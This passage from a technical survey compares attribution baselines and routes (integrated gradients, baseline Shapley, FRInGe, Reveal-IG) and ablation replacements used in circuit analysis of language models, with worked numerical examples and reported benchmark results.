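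Integrated gradients can correct for some of a generator's mistakes, since a changed pixel gets a high score only if the classifier responds to it. When Geiger and colleagues compared their scores with the plain difference between the scan and the autoencoder's counterfactual, 87 to 97 percent of the plain difference lay outside the outlines, compared with 61 to 88 percent of the attribution. This correction has limits, because the autoencoder's supposedly healthy X-rays were still 388 units from real healthy ones on a measure based on the classifier's features, while real diseased X-rays were 414 units away. For brain scans, the distance fell from 1,240 to 291.

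A user can also test each explanation. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) discard a counterfactual if the classifier gives the new class a probability below 0.8. They then paste the highest-scoring parts of the real image into each remaining counterfactual and check whether the classifier returns to its original answer. If a small pasted area is enough, it contains something the classifier uses, even if the generator also altered the background unnecessarily. The test cannot detect a feature that the generator left unchanged, because it appears in both images.

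### Quirks of the classifier

Ordinary gradient searches for an image that changes the classifier's answer tend to find adversarial examples, with changes too slight to see, instead of images with meaningful changes (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025, *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*). The usual remedy is to search among the images that a generative model can produce.

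A realistic counterfactual can still change a classifier's answer by exploiting its quirks. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether counterfactuals that changed a classifier's answer also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate it, as a genuine change should. The classifier judged whether faces were smiling, and the researchers had added a copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles. Three existing methods that used a diffusion model to keep the images realistic passed in 12, 15 and 56 percent of cases. The researchers' own method, which searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier with fewer quirks to exploit, passed every time.

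Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, want an audit to expose such quirks, as when a medically meaningless change to a few pixels turns "healthy" into "diseased". Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. A counterfactual that exploits a quirk reveals a real property of the classifier, but the resulting scores will mislead a doctor who reads them as a description of the disease. The diffusion method of Geiger and colleagues avoids the problem in a different way. Its generator never uses the classifier, so it cannot search for the classifier's weaknesses, but the finished image may not change the classifier's answer.

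### Several counterfactuals for one input

There is usually more than one way to change a classifier's answer. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes going from an image to a counterfactual as a one-to-many mapping, in which a program has to pick one of the possible counterfactuals at random. Bender and colleagues found that they could make a classifier stop labeling a person as blond either by darkening the hair or by making the face look more masculine, for instance by adding a beard.

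Two counterfactuals can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, even when both are perfectly realistic and each changes a single feature. In the multiplying model, let x₁ be 1 for light hair and x₂ be 1 for a face without a beard, so that the model predicts "blond" only if both are 1. For a person with light hair and no beard, the counterfactual with dark hair gives hair a score of 1 and the beard a score of 0. The counterfactual with a beard gives hair a score of 0 and the beard a score of 1.

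Averaging over the two gives each feature 0.5, the same as baseline Shapley with both features absent. But the average has to include both kinds of counterfactual. Geiger and colleagues draw their 50 images from around one latent code, or from one partly noised scan, so most are probably variations on the same change. That would explain why averaging moved the shares in their table by no more than 0.02. Bender and colleagues prevent each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones. They suggest using these counterfactuals as baselines for attribution but do not try it.

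Even a varied set of counterfactuals needs weights, because a plain average depends on how often the generator makes each change. If the generator darkens the hair in nine runs out of ten and adds a beard in the tenth, the average scores are 0.9 for the hair and 0.1 for the beard, although the model treats the two features identically.

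## Does the route from baseline to input matter when nobody knows it?

Even a perfect counterfactual fixes only the two ends of the comparison. A brain scan and its healthy version may differ in thousands of pixels, which could change all together, one at a time or in some combination. The scores can depend on which route the calculation follows, and the data can't show which one is real. Usually there is no real route, since a photograph, for example, isn't made by changing the pixels of a black image in some order.

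The route affects the scores only if features interact. If a model is a sum of terms, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the change in its own term, whichever route is taken.

### Dividing the joint part

Sundararajan and Najmi compare two routes on a model that cubes the sum of its features:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³

The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 216 at the explained input (5, 1). Changing only feature 1 raises the output to 125, and changing only feature 2 raises it to 1. The remaining 90 appears only when both have changed, and how much of it each feature receives depends on the route.

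| Route from (0, 0) to (5, 1) | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 changes first | 125 | 91 |
| Feature 2 changes first | 215 | 1 |
| Average of the two orders (baseline Shapley) | 170 | 46 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 180 | 36 |

In the first two rows, the whole 90 goes to whichever feature changes last. Baseline Shapley averages the two orders, so each feature gets 45. On the straight line, the features are 5α and α, so their sum is 6α and the gradient for each is 3(6α)² = 108α². The gradient averages 36 as α goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying that average by the distances, 5 and 1, gives 180 and 36, so integrated gradients divides the 90 into 55 and 35.

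The split is uneven because integrated gradients divides each product among its features according to how often each one appears in it. Multiplying out the cube gives two joint terms, 3x₁²x₂ = 75 and 3x₁x₂² = 15. Feature 1 appears twice in the first and once in the second, so it gets two thirds of 75 and one third of 15. A more extreme example is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of zeros and both features equal to 2. Integrated gradients gives feature 1 a share of 100/101, while baseline Shapley gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who give this example, consider the equal split naive for a model of this form. Liu and colleagues instead regard the Shapley value as accurate and the straight line as a shortcut that can get the scores of individual features wrong.

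The two methods are closer than they look. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change into m equal steps, treat every step as a separate player in the Shapley formula, and add up the scores of each feature's steps. With m = 1 this is baseline Shapley. With m = 2 there are four steps, two for each feature, which can come in six distinct orders. In the cubic model these give feature 1 scores of 125, 155, 166.25, 188.75, 200 and 215, with an average of 175. For any m the average works out at

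180 − 10/m

When the features change in many small steps taken in random order, one feature rarely gets far ahead of the other. Most routes therefore stay close to the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth model the scores approach those of integrated gradients.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, ran a similar experiment on a model whose output depends only on the distance from the centre. Ordinary Shapley scores varied with direction, following the two axes. This pattern weakened as they revealed each feature in more and smaller steps.

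### The scarcer part

Sundararajan and Najmi's other example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with the same baseline and input. It gives the number of motorcycles a workshop can build from x₁ frames and x₂ engines if each motorcycle needs one of each. With five frames and one engine, the workshop can build one motorcycle, and attribution divides the credit for it between the frames and the engine.

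Along the straight line there are always fewer engines than frames, so an extra frame makes no difference. Integrated gradients therefore gives the frames 0 and the engine 1. In baseline Shapley, the part added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1, so each scores 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi report baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, but these do not follow from their definition. They define an absent feature as one that takes its baseline value, here 0, so the output with only one feature present is 0, whether that is min(5, 0) or min(0, 1). The printed scores would follow if the absent feature were dropped from the minimum, leaving outputs of 5 and 1. A negative score is also impossible here, because raising a feature from 0 never lowers the minimum. Their conclusion that neither method is obviously better still holds with the corrected scores, because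 integrated gradients identifies the bottleneck, while baseline Shapley reflects that neither feature is useful alone.

### Friedman's theorem

Economists faced the same problem when dividing a shared cost among the people who cause it. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved a theorem about such methods, which Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, restate for machine learning. Suppose that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, changes smoothly and never falls when someone demands more, and that nobody can have a negative share. A method then satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy property if and only if its scores are a weighted average over routes:

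φᵢ = Σ p(r) × (score of feature i along route r)

The routes r are monotone, meaning that no feature moves backwards. The weights p(r) are nonnegative and sum to 1 (or integrate to 1 if there are infinitely many routes). The weights may depend on the baseline and the input but not on the function being explained. Integrated gradients puts all the weight on the straight line, while baseline Shapley gives weight 1/n! to each of the n! orders in which n features can change.

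The 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients applied this theorem to neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues found that it does not carry over directly, because a network's output can fall when a feature rises, so negative scores must be allowed. Routes that double back then satisfy the same three properties. For example, in the model x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a route can pass through (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) before ending at (1, 1). Feature 1 then scores −1 and feature 2 scores 2. The scores sum to 1, which is the change in output, but feature 1's score is negative even though raising feature 1 never lowers the output.

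Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such routes by adding a property called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature have a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. With this addition the theorem holds for smooth networks, and they extend it to networks with ReLUs under some technical conditions. The theorem still doesn't determine the weights, so in the cubic model it allows any score for feature 1 from 125 to 215.

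### Properties that single out one method

More properties can narrow the choice. Besides the four basic properties, baseline Shapley and integrated gradients share indifference to units, so measuring a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit changes neither. Sundararajan and Najmi add one more property to get each method:

- Demand monotonicity singles out baseline Shapley. If raising a feature can't lower the output, it can't lower the feature's score either.
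- Proportionality singles out integrated gradients. If the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values.

Their proofs had the same gap as the 2017 claim, and Lundstrom and colleagues closed it with non-decreasing positivity.

The two examples show a drawback of each method. In the cubic model, the features are in the ratio 5 to 1, but their baseline Shapley scores are 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. In the workshop, suppose there is one engine and fractions of a frame are allowed. With 0.9 frames, frames are the scarcer part, so integrated gradients gives them the full score of 0.9. With 1.1 frames, it gives them 0, although adding frames never reduces the output. Their baseline Shapley score rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can jump in this way in networks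 with ReLU or max functions.

Proportionality comes from problems such as dividing the return on a joint investment in proportion to what each person put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for attribution, and they also give an argument for the straight line that does not use it. Among methods that follow a single monotone route, only the straight line satisfies both symmetry and invariance to units. Symmetry alone does not single out the straight line, because a route could be straight when two features have equal values and bend when they do not. But the argument assumes a single route, which excludes baseline Shapley. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one attribution method is best, and note that no method of sharing costs can have every desirable property.

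### An argument from rotating the axes

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post by an AI safety organisation, argues for the straight line inside a network. A hidden layer's activations are a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The choice of axes for that space is largely a matter of convention. If we rotate the axes so that one of them points along the arrow, every other coordinate becomes zero, and the post requires the remaining one to get the entire score.

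The proof sketch starts from Friedman's weighted average of routes. Any route other than the straight line leaves the arrow at some point. If such a route has any weight, one can construct a function that gives a score to a direction at right angles to the arrow, which breaks the requirement. All the weight must therefore be on the straight line.

This proof works only if the route stays fixed while the axes rotate. Baseline Shapley passes the test if we recalculate it with the new axes, because only one coordinate then differs from the baseline, and that coordinate gets the whole score. So the argument shows that baseline Shapley's routes depend on the choice of axes, while the straight line does not. This is a serious objection if the axes are arbitrary, as in many hidden layers, but it matters much less for a loan application, where nobody needs an explanation in terms of a mixture of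 age and income.

The requirement also makes some explanations trivial. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers acknowledged that for a single example, the direction that matters is always the one the activations point in. The researchers therefore combined scores from many examples to learn how a layer works.

### Is completeness worth having?

Another commenter on the Apollo Research post doubted that anyone should care about the gradient at the baseline or that attributions need completeness. In their view, no sensible attribution method has completeness, and neither does any sensible way of dividing credit in general. A defender of the post replied that scores must be normalised in some way to count as attributions, but was open to counterarguments.

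At the input (5, 1), the cubic model's gradient is 108 for both features. Multiplying it by the feature values gives 540 and 108, which add up to 648, three times the output. Integrated gradients replaces 108 with 36, the average gradient along the line from baseline to input, and the total falls to 216, which matches the output. The gradient equals 36 about 58 percent of the way along the line, so the average has no obvious use for someone who wants to know how the model responds near (5, 1).

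The route may not matter if we don't require completeness. Setting feature 1 back to its baseline value lowers the output by 215, and doing the same with feature 2 lowers it by 91. Each number measures the effect of one change and requires only a baseline. But their sum, 306, exceeds the total change because both include the joint part of 90. Completeness is therefore necessary for dividing a total, such as an insurance premium, but not for finding out what each change would do.

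*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows how to give less weight to gradients near the baseline. The method draws new baselines at random along the straight line and averages the resulting scores. A gradient counts only for the baselines that come before it on the line, so if all positions are equally likely, its weight rises steadily from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input. In the cubic model the scores become 135 and 27, which add up to 162, the model's output at the input minus its average output along the line. Their ratio is still 5 to 1, because every new baseline lies on the same route.

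### Strange inputs along the way

The route also determines which inputs the model evaluates. From a black baseline, the straight-line route passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, while baseline Shapley produces images in which some pixels are black and the rest come from the photograph. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these mixtures less realistic than the dimmed copies, but a network may not have learned from very dark photographs either.

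The model's behaviour far from the explained input can then influence the explanation. Murphy and Shrestha explained one fixed input while moving a small bump in a model's output around a circle. The bump was always far from the input, but the integrated gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input. The researchers call such effects shadows.

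Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace much of the noise in image explanations to the straight line from baseline to input. At many points on this line, individual pixels have large gradients even though moving along the line barely changes the output. Gradients at different points tend to be similar, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling, and irrelevant pixels accumulate scores. At each step, the researchers' method changes only the 10 percent of unfinished pixels with the smallest gradients, until every pixel reaches its value in the photograph. To avoid off-distribution inputs, they can force the route to return to the straight line at chosen points, but returning too often brings the noise back. This safeguard uses closeness to the line as a sign of realism, even though the images on the line are themselves artificially darkened.

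Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, take nearly the opposite approach. They agree that the choice of route makes the meaning of the scores ambiguous, and they resolve this by preferring the route whose scores are most concentrated on a few features, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 rather than 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Their algorithm looks for such a route by first moving the pixels that seem likely to raise the output most. Of the two one-at-a-time orders for the cubic model, the rule selects the one with scores of 215 and 1. It doesn't settle the workshop case, because one order gives all the credit to the frames and the other gives it all to the engine, so the two are equally concentrated. Nothing about the model makes the most uneven division the correct one, although it does give a map that is easier to read.

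Both methods let the route depend on the model, which Friedman's theorem does not allow. The route for the average of two models may differ from the route for either one, so the averaged model's scores may not equal the average of the two models' scores.

Murphy and Shrestha replace the single moving input with a cloud of random ones. For images, the cloud starts as noise unrelated to the photograph, then moves towards it and narrows. Their method, Reveal-IG, attributes the change in the model's average output over the cloud. Because the early clouds are broad, a distant bump affects only a small part of them, which weakens the shadows but doesn't remove them. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, the method came first or second on every test in their main comparison. The user must still choose how fast the cloud narrows and how much noise remains at the end.

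### A route chosen by the network's predictions

FRInGe, from Martino and Tschiatschek, plans the route in terms of the network's predictions and derives the pixel changes from it. This route runs from the prediction for the photograph to the uniform prediction. To find the shortest route, the method takes the square root of each class's probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so every prediction becomes a point on a sphere, and the shortest route is an arc. With two classes, the point halfway along the arc from certainty to a 50 percent prediction is about 85 percent, whereas the midpoint of a straight line would be 75 percent.

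The algorithm then turns this arc into a series of images:

1. It places evenly spaced waypoints along the arc.
2. It looks for a change to the image that moves the network's prediction towards the next waypoint, with penalties on large and jagged changes.
3. It limits the step, both in how far the pixels move and in how much it expects the prediction to change.
4. It multiplies each pixel's change by the average of its gradients before and after the step, and adds the result to that pixel's score.

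After the last waypoint, it reverses the signs so that the scores run towards the photograph instead of away from it.

Martino and Tschiatschek describe this geometry as canonical because, apart from an overall scale, it is the only one that meets a standard requirement in statistics. This is a good argument for the arc, but an arc through predictions doesn't determine a route through inputs. In the cubic model, every monotone route from (0, 0) to (5, 1) passes through the same outputs from 0 to 216, including the one that gives feature 1 a score of 125 and the one that gives it 215. In FRInGe, the penalties and limits determine which route is used, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the route depend on how the input is represented.

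The table compares four of the methods on two networks, using an insertion test and a magnitude test. Both tests restore the highest-scoring pixels first, and higher results are better. The insertion test uses only the ranking of the pixels, while the magnitude test also uses the sizes of their scores.

| Method | Magnitude, ResNet-18 | Magnitude, Inception-v3 | Insertion, ResNet-18 | Insertion, Inception-v3 |
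|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.443 | 0.673 | 0.415 | 0.647 |
| Gradual blurring | 0.577 | 0.735 | 0.563 | 0.758 |
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.761 | 0.492 | 0.709 |
| FRInGe with two classes | 0.601 | 0.743 | 0.541 | 0.723 |

FRInGe does better than the straight line in all four columns. It also beats two other curved-route methods on the magnitude tests for all six networks in the study. Gradual blurring may do well at insertion partly because the insertion test also uses blurred images.

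The evidence for the arc itself is weaker, since the method did worse without its smoothing penalties. The version in the last row of the table combines all the other classes into one, which changes the arc and needs less computation. After separate tuning, it did better than the original on three of the four main tests for five of the six networks. A curved route doesn't guarantee stable scores either. When the researchers altered the images slightly, FRInGe's scores typically changed less than those of integrated gradients on two networks and more on the other four.

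### Averaging over unknown routes

When nobody knows the route, averaging over many may seem safer than relying on one. Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2023) argue in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* that a single route is too unreliable to explain a neural network, so they average each feature's score over many random routes. A ReLU network is linear within each of a vast number of small regions. A feature's score depends on its slopes in the regions the route crosses, so a different route can give a different score.

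Sundararajan and Najmi similarly suggest averaging over baselines when no single one is compelling. The two arguments are separate in these papers, but they can be combined. Someone who knows neither what the alternative was nor how the features would have changed can average over both baselines and routes.

An average needs weights, though, and these are just as unknown as the route. Even with equal weights, the result depends on what counts as a route. Friedman's theorem allows equal weighting of either the two orders in which whole features can change or all orders of very small steps. In the cubic model, the first gives feature 1 a score of 170 and the second gives almost 180.

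Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution over routes is hard to define and use a random process instead. Each feature gets its own schedule, made by breaking its total change into random pieces that happen at random times. A setting c controls how even the pieces are. With c near 0, each feature makes its whole change in one jump at a random moment, so the features change in random order, as in the Shapley value. With a very large c, every schedule approaches a steady change and the route approaches the straight line. For the cubic model, the average score of feature 1 is 180 − 10/(c + 1), which rises from the baseline Shapley score of 170 at c = 0 toward the integrated gradients score of 180 as c grows. On photographs, the researchers found that high values of c gave noisy maps and low values gave a checkered pattern in the background.

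The average did very well in their tests. On the VGG-16 network, it scored 0.443 for insertion, against 0.096 for integrated gradients and 0.110 for the guided version. FullGrad, a method that follows no route, scored 0.415, so we can't infer much about routes from a high score on this test.

If the features really did change in some order, an average over the possible orders can be read as an expected score. A hospital might know that a patient's blood pressure and kidney function both worsened, but not which came first. Records of similar patients could supply the weights for the average. The result could still be wrong for every patient, because if the model behaves like the workshop, each order gives all the credit to one feature, and a score of 0.5 each is never correct. For a photograph there is no order to estimate, so equal weights are a convention for dividing the joint part, and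 more data can't confirm or correct them.

Jeon and colleagues also keep the spread of each pixel's scores across routes, which separates pixels that score highly on nearly every route from those that do so only on some. In the cubic model, reporting a range of 125 to 215 for feature 1 would require no weights. The range shrinks if the baseline is closer to the input. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (4, 0) reduces the joint part from 90 to 30, and feature 1 then scores between 61 and 91 on every monotone route.

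## What should replace a component removed inside a network?

Choosing a baseline is harder inside a network than at its inputs. A doctor can see that a blood sugar of zero is a bad comparison, but nobody can tell by looking whether a list of several hundred activations is. Researchers need such a list when they trace how a language model arrives at an answer. They ablate components, replacing a component's output with other values, and measure how the answer changes.

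The components are usually attention heads, which move information between the words of a prompt, and MLP blocks, which process the information gathered at each word. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the design behind most language models, has no null value for a component's output, so a removed component needs a substitute, just as a missing input feature does.

### Five replacements

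Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements and propose a new one. One of their test cases is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the language model GPT-2-small completes with "John". If A(x) is a component's output on a prompt x, the replacements are:

- Zero ablation writes in 0.
- Mean ablation writes in E[A(X′)], the component's average output over a set of prompts.
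- Resample ablation writes in A(X′), its output on another prompt drawn at random from the set.
- Paired-counterfactual ablation writes in A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matching prompt without the information under study, for example the same sentence with random names.
- Optimal ablation writes in a constant a*, chosen so that the ablated model's predictions stay as close as possible to the original ones on average.

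*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the average may carry the information that a name comes next, and mean ablation leaves that information in place.

Neither zero nor the mean is always the less damaging replacement. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero did significantly less damage than the mean in image networks, while Li and Janson found that the mean did less damage for the typical component of GPT-2-small.

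Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend replacing activations with those from a paired prompt, because the researcher can then choose which difference to study. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can substitute activations from "The Louvre is in". Substituting activations from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language.

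Like generated counterfactuals, paired prompts can't reveal a component that responds identically to both prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads, the comparison misses components that register only that the answer is a country. Researchers also have to devise suitable pairs for each task, which Li and Janson note may be impossible for some tasks.

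### Averaging the activation or the outputs

Let y be the activation being replaced, x the rest of what the network takes from the prompt, and f(x, y) the output. Three calculations are easy to confuse:

- mean ablation computes f(x, E[y])
- one resample computes f(x, y), with y from another prompt
- the full average computes E[f(x, y)]

The first and the last differ for the same reason that an average baseline and an average of scores can differ at the inputs. They agree if f is linear in y. For a nonlinear example, take

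f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y)

with x = 1 on every prompt, and let y be −2 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half. The intact model then outputs 0 or 5. The table shows what happens to a prompt with y = 4, and how far the ablated model is from the intact one over both kinds of prompt.

| Replacement for y | Output | Drop from 5 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Mean, y = 1 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 |
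| One resample | 0 or 5 | 5 or 0 | 12.5 |
| Full average of the outputs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Optimal constant, y = 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The last two rows agree because x never varies here and the error is squared. In general they differ.

In an online discussion of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), a commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a way to approximate resampling with less compute. One of the researchers replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods only write in different values, and that resampling biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The commenter had meant the full average over all the alternative prompts, and regarded both mean ablation, f(x, E[y]), and a single resample, f(x, y), as approximations of it that take less compute.

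If the full average is the goal, the commenter is right. In the table, mean ablation differs from it by 0.5 however many prompts go into the mean, while an average over resamples approaches it as the number of resamples grows. But it may take many resamples to do better than the mean. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found substantial variance between prompts. With outputs of 0 or 5, an average over 15 draws has a standard error of about 0.65, which is larger than mean ablation's error of 0.5.

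The researcher's point about bias also holds, and drawing more resamples doesn't always remove the bias. The same team tested a circuit, a part of a network that researchers believe carries out a task. In this case, the task was recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation could reduce the model to guessing, with 33 percent accuracy. Resampling reduced accuracy to 0 because it pushed the model towards another particular sport. If every resample gives a wrong answer, the average accuracy stays at 0 no matter how many resamples are drawn. In the table, too, averaging the outputs before measuring the error gives 6.25, while averaging the errors of the individual resamples gives 12.5.

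### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing tests a proposed explanation of a network by replacing the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network still performs as well. Its developers resample these activations, and they gave three reasons for not using zero or the mean.

The first problem is that a component may never produce either value. In the example above, y is always −2 or 4, so neither 0 nor the mean of 1 ever occurs, and the network was never trained to handle them. Another remedy, from *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), is to sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replace its activation with the most common value.

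An unfamiliar value can also make performance look better or worse by accident. Suppose a model happens to predict larger numbers whenever an unimportant activation is at its mean. Mean ablation will then seem to hurt performance on cases where the model usually predicts too high, and to improve it on cases where the model usually predicts too low.

Third, a constant removes variation that may matter to the network. The developers give the example of a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. The network normally uses a module M2, but when M2 outputs zero, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is also zero, both zero and mean ablation make the network switch to M3, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling replaces M2's output with its output from another prompt, which doesn't cause the switch, so performance drops.

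McGrath and colleagues also call resampling probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is an activation that occurs naturally. But a natural value may not fit with the other activations. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can almost always be worked out from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that has never occurred in the network. Realism is therefore a weaker argument for resampling than it seems.

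### Does the ablation define the task?

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that measured faithfulness and found that no two used the same procedure.

Their main case was the circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 for prompts like the one about Mary and John. The score is the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name, as a percentage of the gap in the full model. The original study reported 87 percent, using mean ablation. Miller and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time:

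- Resampling gave systematically lower scores than the mean. The difference was significant when they ablated whole components (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated single connections between components.
- Ablating connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. The median was well over 100 percent in the version that best matched the original hypothesis.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only the positions specified by the circuit, lowered the scores.
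- Computing the mean from more prompts raised them.

The researchers suspect that a mean over only a few prompts, like a single resample, still pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100 percent can hide large errors in both directions.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from code, so its correct algorithm is known. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include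 the connection.

An earlier study had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resampling to search for it, and its three search algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and worked with connections throughout, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly. For GPT-2, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if the researcher takes it as given that the output will be a name.

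In the online discussion, one commenter objected that the term "mean ablation" is incomplete without a set of prompts, and suggested that a mean over ordinary web text should work as well as zero ablation does. The suggestion fits the researchers' argument, because few web pages call for a name at the same point, so such a mean would not carry the information that a name is needed there.

But the argument does not explain all the reported differences. Mean and resample ablation over the same prompts both keep what those prompts have in common and delete what varies, so by this reasoning they define the same task. Yet the two methods gave different scores for the GPT-2 circuit. That gap must come from how the model reacts to the replacement values.

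### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It can remove information the model needed, which they call deletion, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can, for example, make the model treat the prompt as a different one or contradict information from other components. Resampling Mary's name as Susan's does both, because it removes the original name and passes a false one to later layers. Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should reflect deletion alone.

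Optimal ablation is meant to minimise spoofing. It replaces the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can do better, because a random replacement's average loss is the average of the losses of the constants it draws from, and the best constant's loss can't be higher than that average. In the table, replacing the output with −2 or with 4 gives an error of 12.5, so resampling between them also gives 12.5, while the best constant gives 6.25.

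For the median attention head or MLP block of GPT-2-small on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation caused 11.1 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. The theorem guarantees that optimal ablation causes the least loss, but not that the differences are this large. If Li and Janson's argument is right, most of the loss that earlier methods measured came from spoofing.

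Paired counterfactuals give a fairer test of optimal ablation, because those replacements depend on the prompt and the theorem does not cover them. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit under each method. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 percent lower than under paired counterfactuals, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation's ranking of single components was also the closest to that of paired counterfactuals, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation.

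Optimal ablation can preserve performance by making the network do something it normally doesn't. Li and Janson acknowledge that a well-chosen constant may activate mechanisms the model wasn't using for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many dormant ones. In the causal scrubbing example, optimal ablation would set M2 to a value that activates the fallback, so M2 would get a low importance score. That score correctly reflects how well the network can do without M2, but not whether the network normally relies on it.

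Such fallbacks occur in real networks. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout. The researchers ablated the layers by resampling, so resampling doesn't prevent the network from compensating either.

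### Removing the circuit or everything else

Recent studies suggest that the choice of replacement matters less when researchers remove a small circuit than when they keep the circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of each other when used to remove the identified components. Keeping only those components preserved the model's prediction in 33 percent of cases with zero ablation and 3 percent with resample ablation.

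The higher figure is not evidence that zero is the better choice. Some components lower the logit of the model's eventual answer, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes their effect too. That logit can then be higher than in the intact model, for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports similar sensitivity in circuits tested with paired prompts. Under mean ablation, a circuit for completing a computer program's documentation scored 0.00 in the model Gemma-3-1B, while one for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. The paper's results are consistent with the score becoming more sensitive as researchers ablate more connections.

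The amount of the model left running during a test can matter as much as the replacement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models. When they kept every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the connections in the circuit, the apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed each circuit, then repeated their main experiments using the mean instead of zero to check whether their conclusions still held. They studied six tasks in five language models, extracting each circuit from 1,000 examples and testing it on 200 others. They selected the circuits with two methods: EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients between paired prompts, and RelP, which uses modified gradients.

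In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of components of the same size, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed minus the accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed, in percentage points.

| Circuit made of | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
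|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

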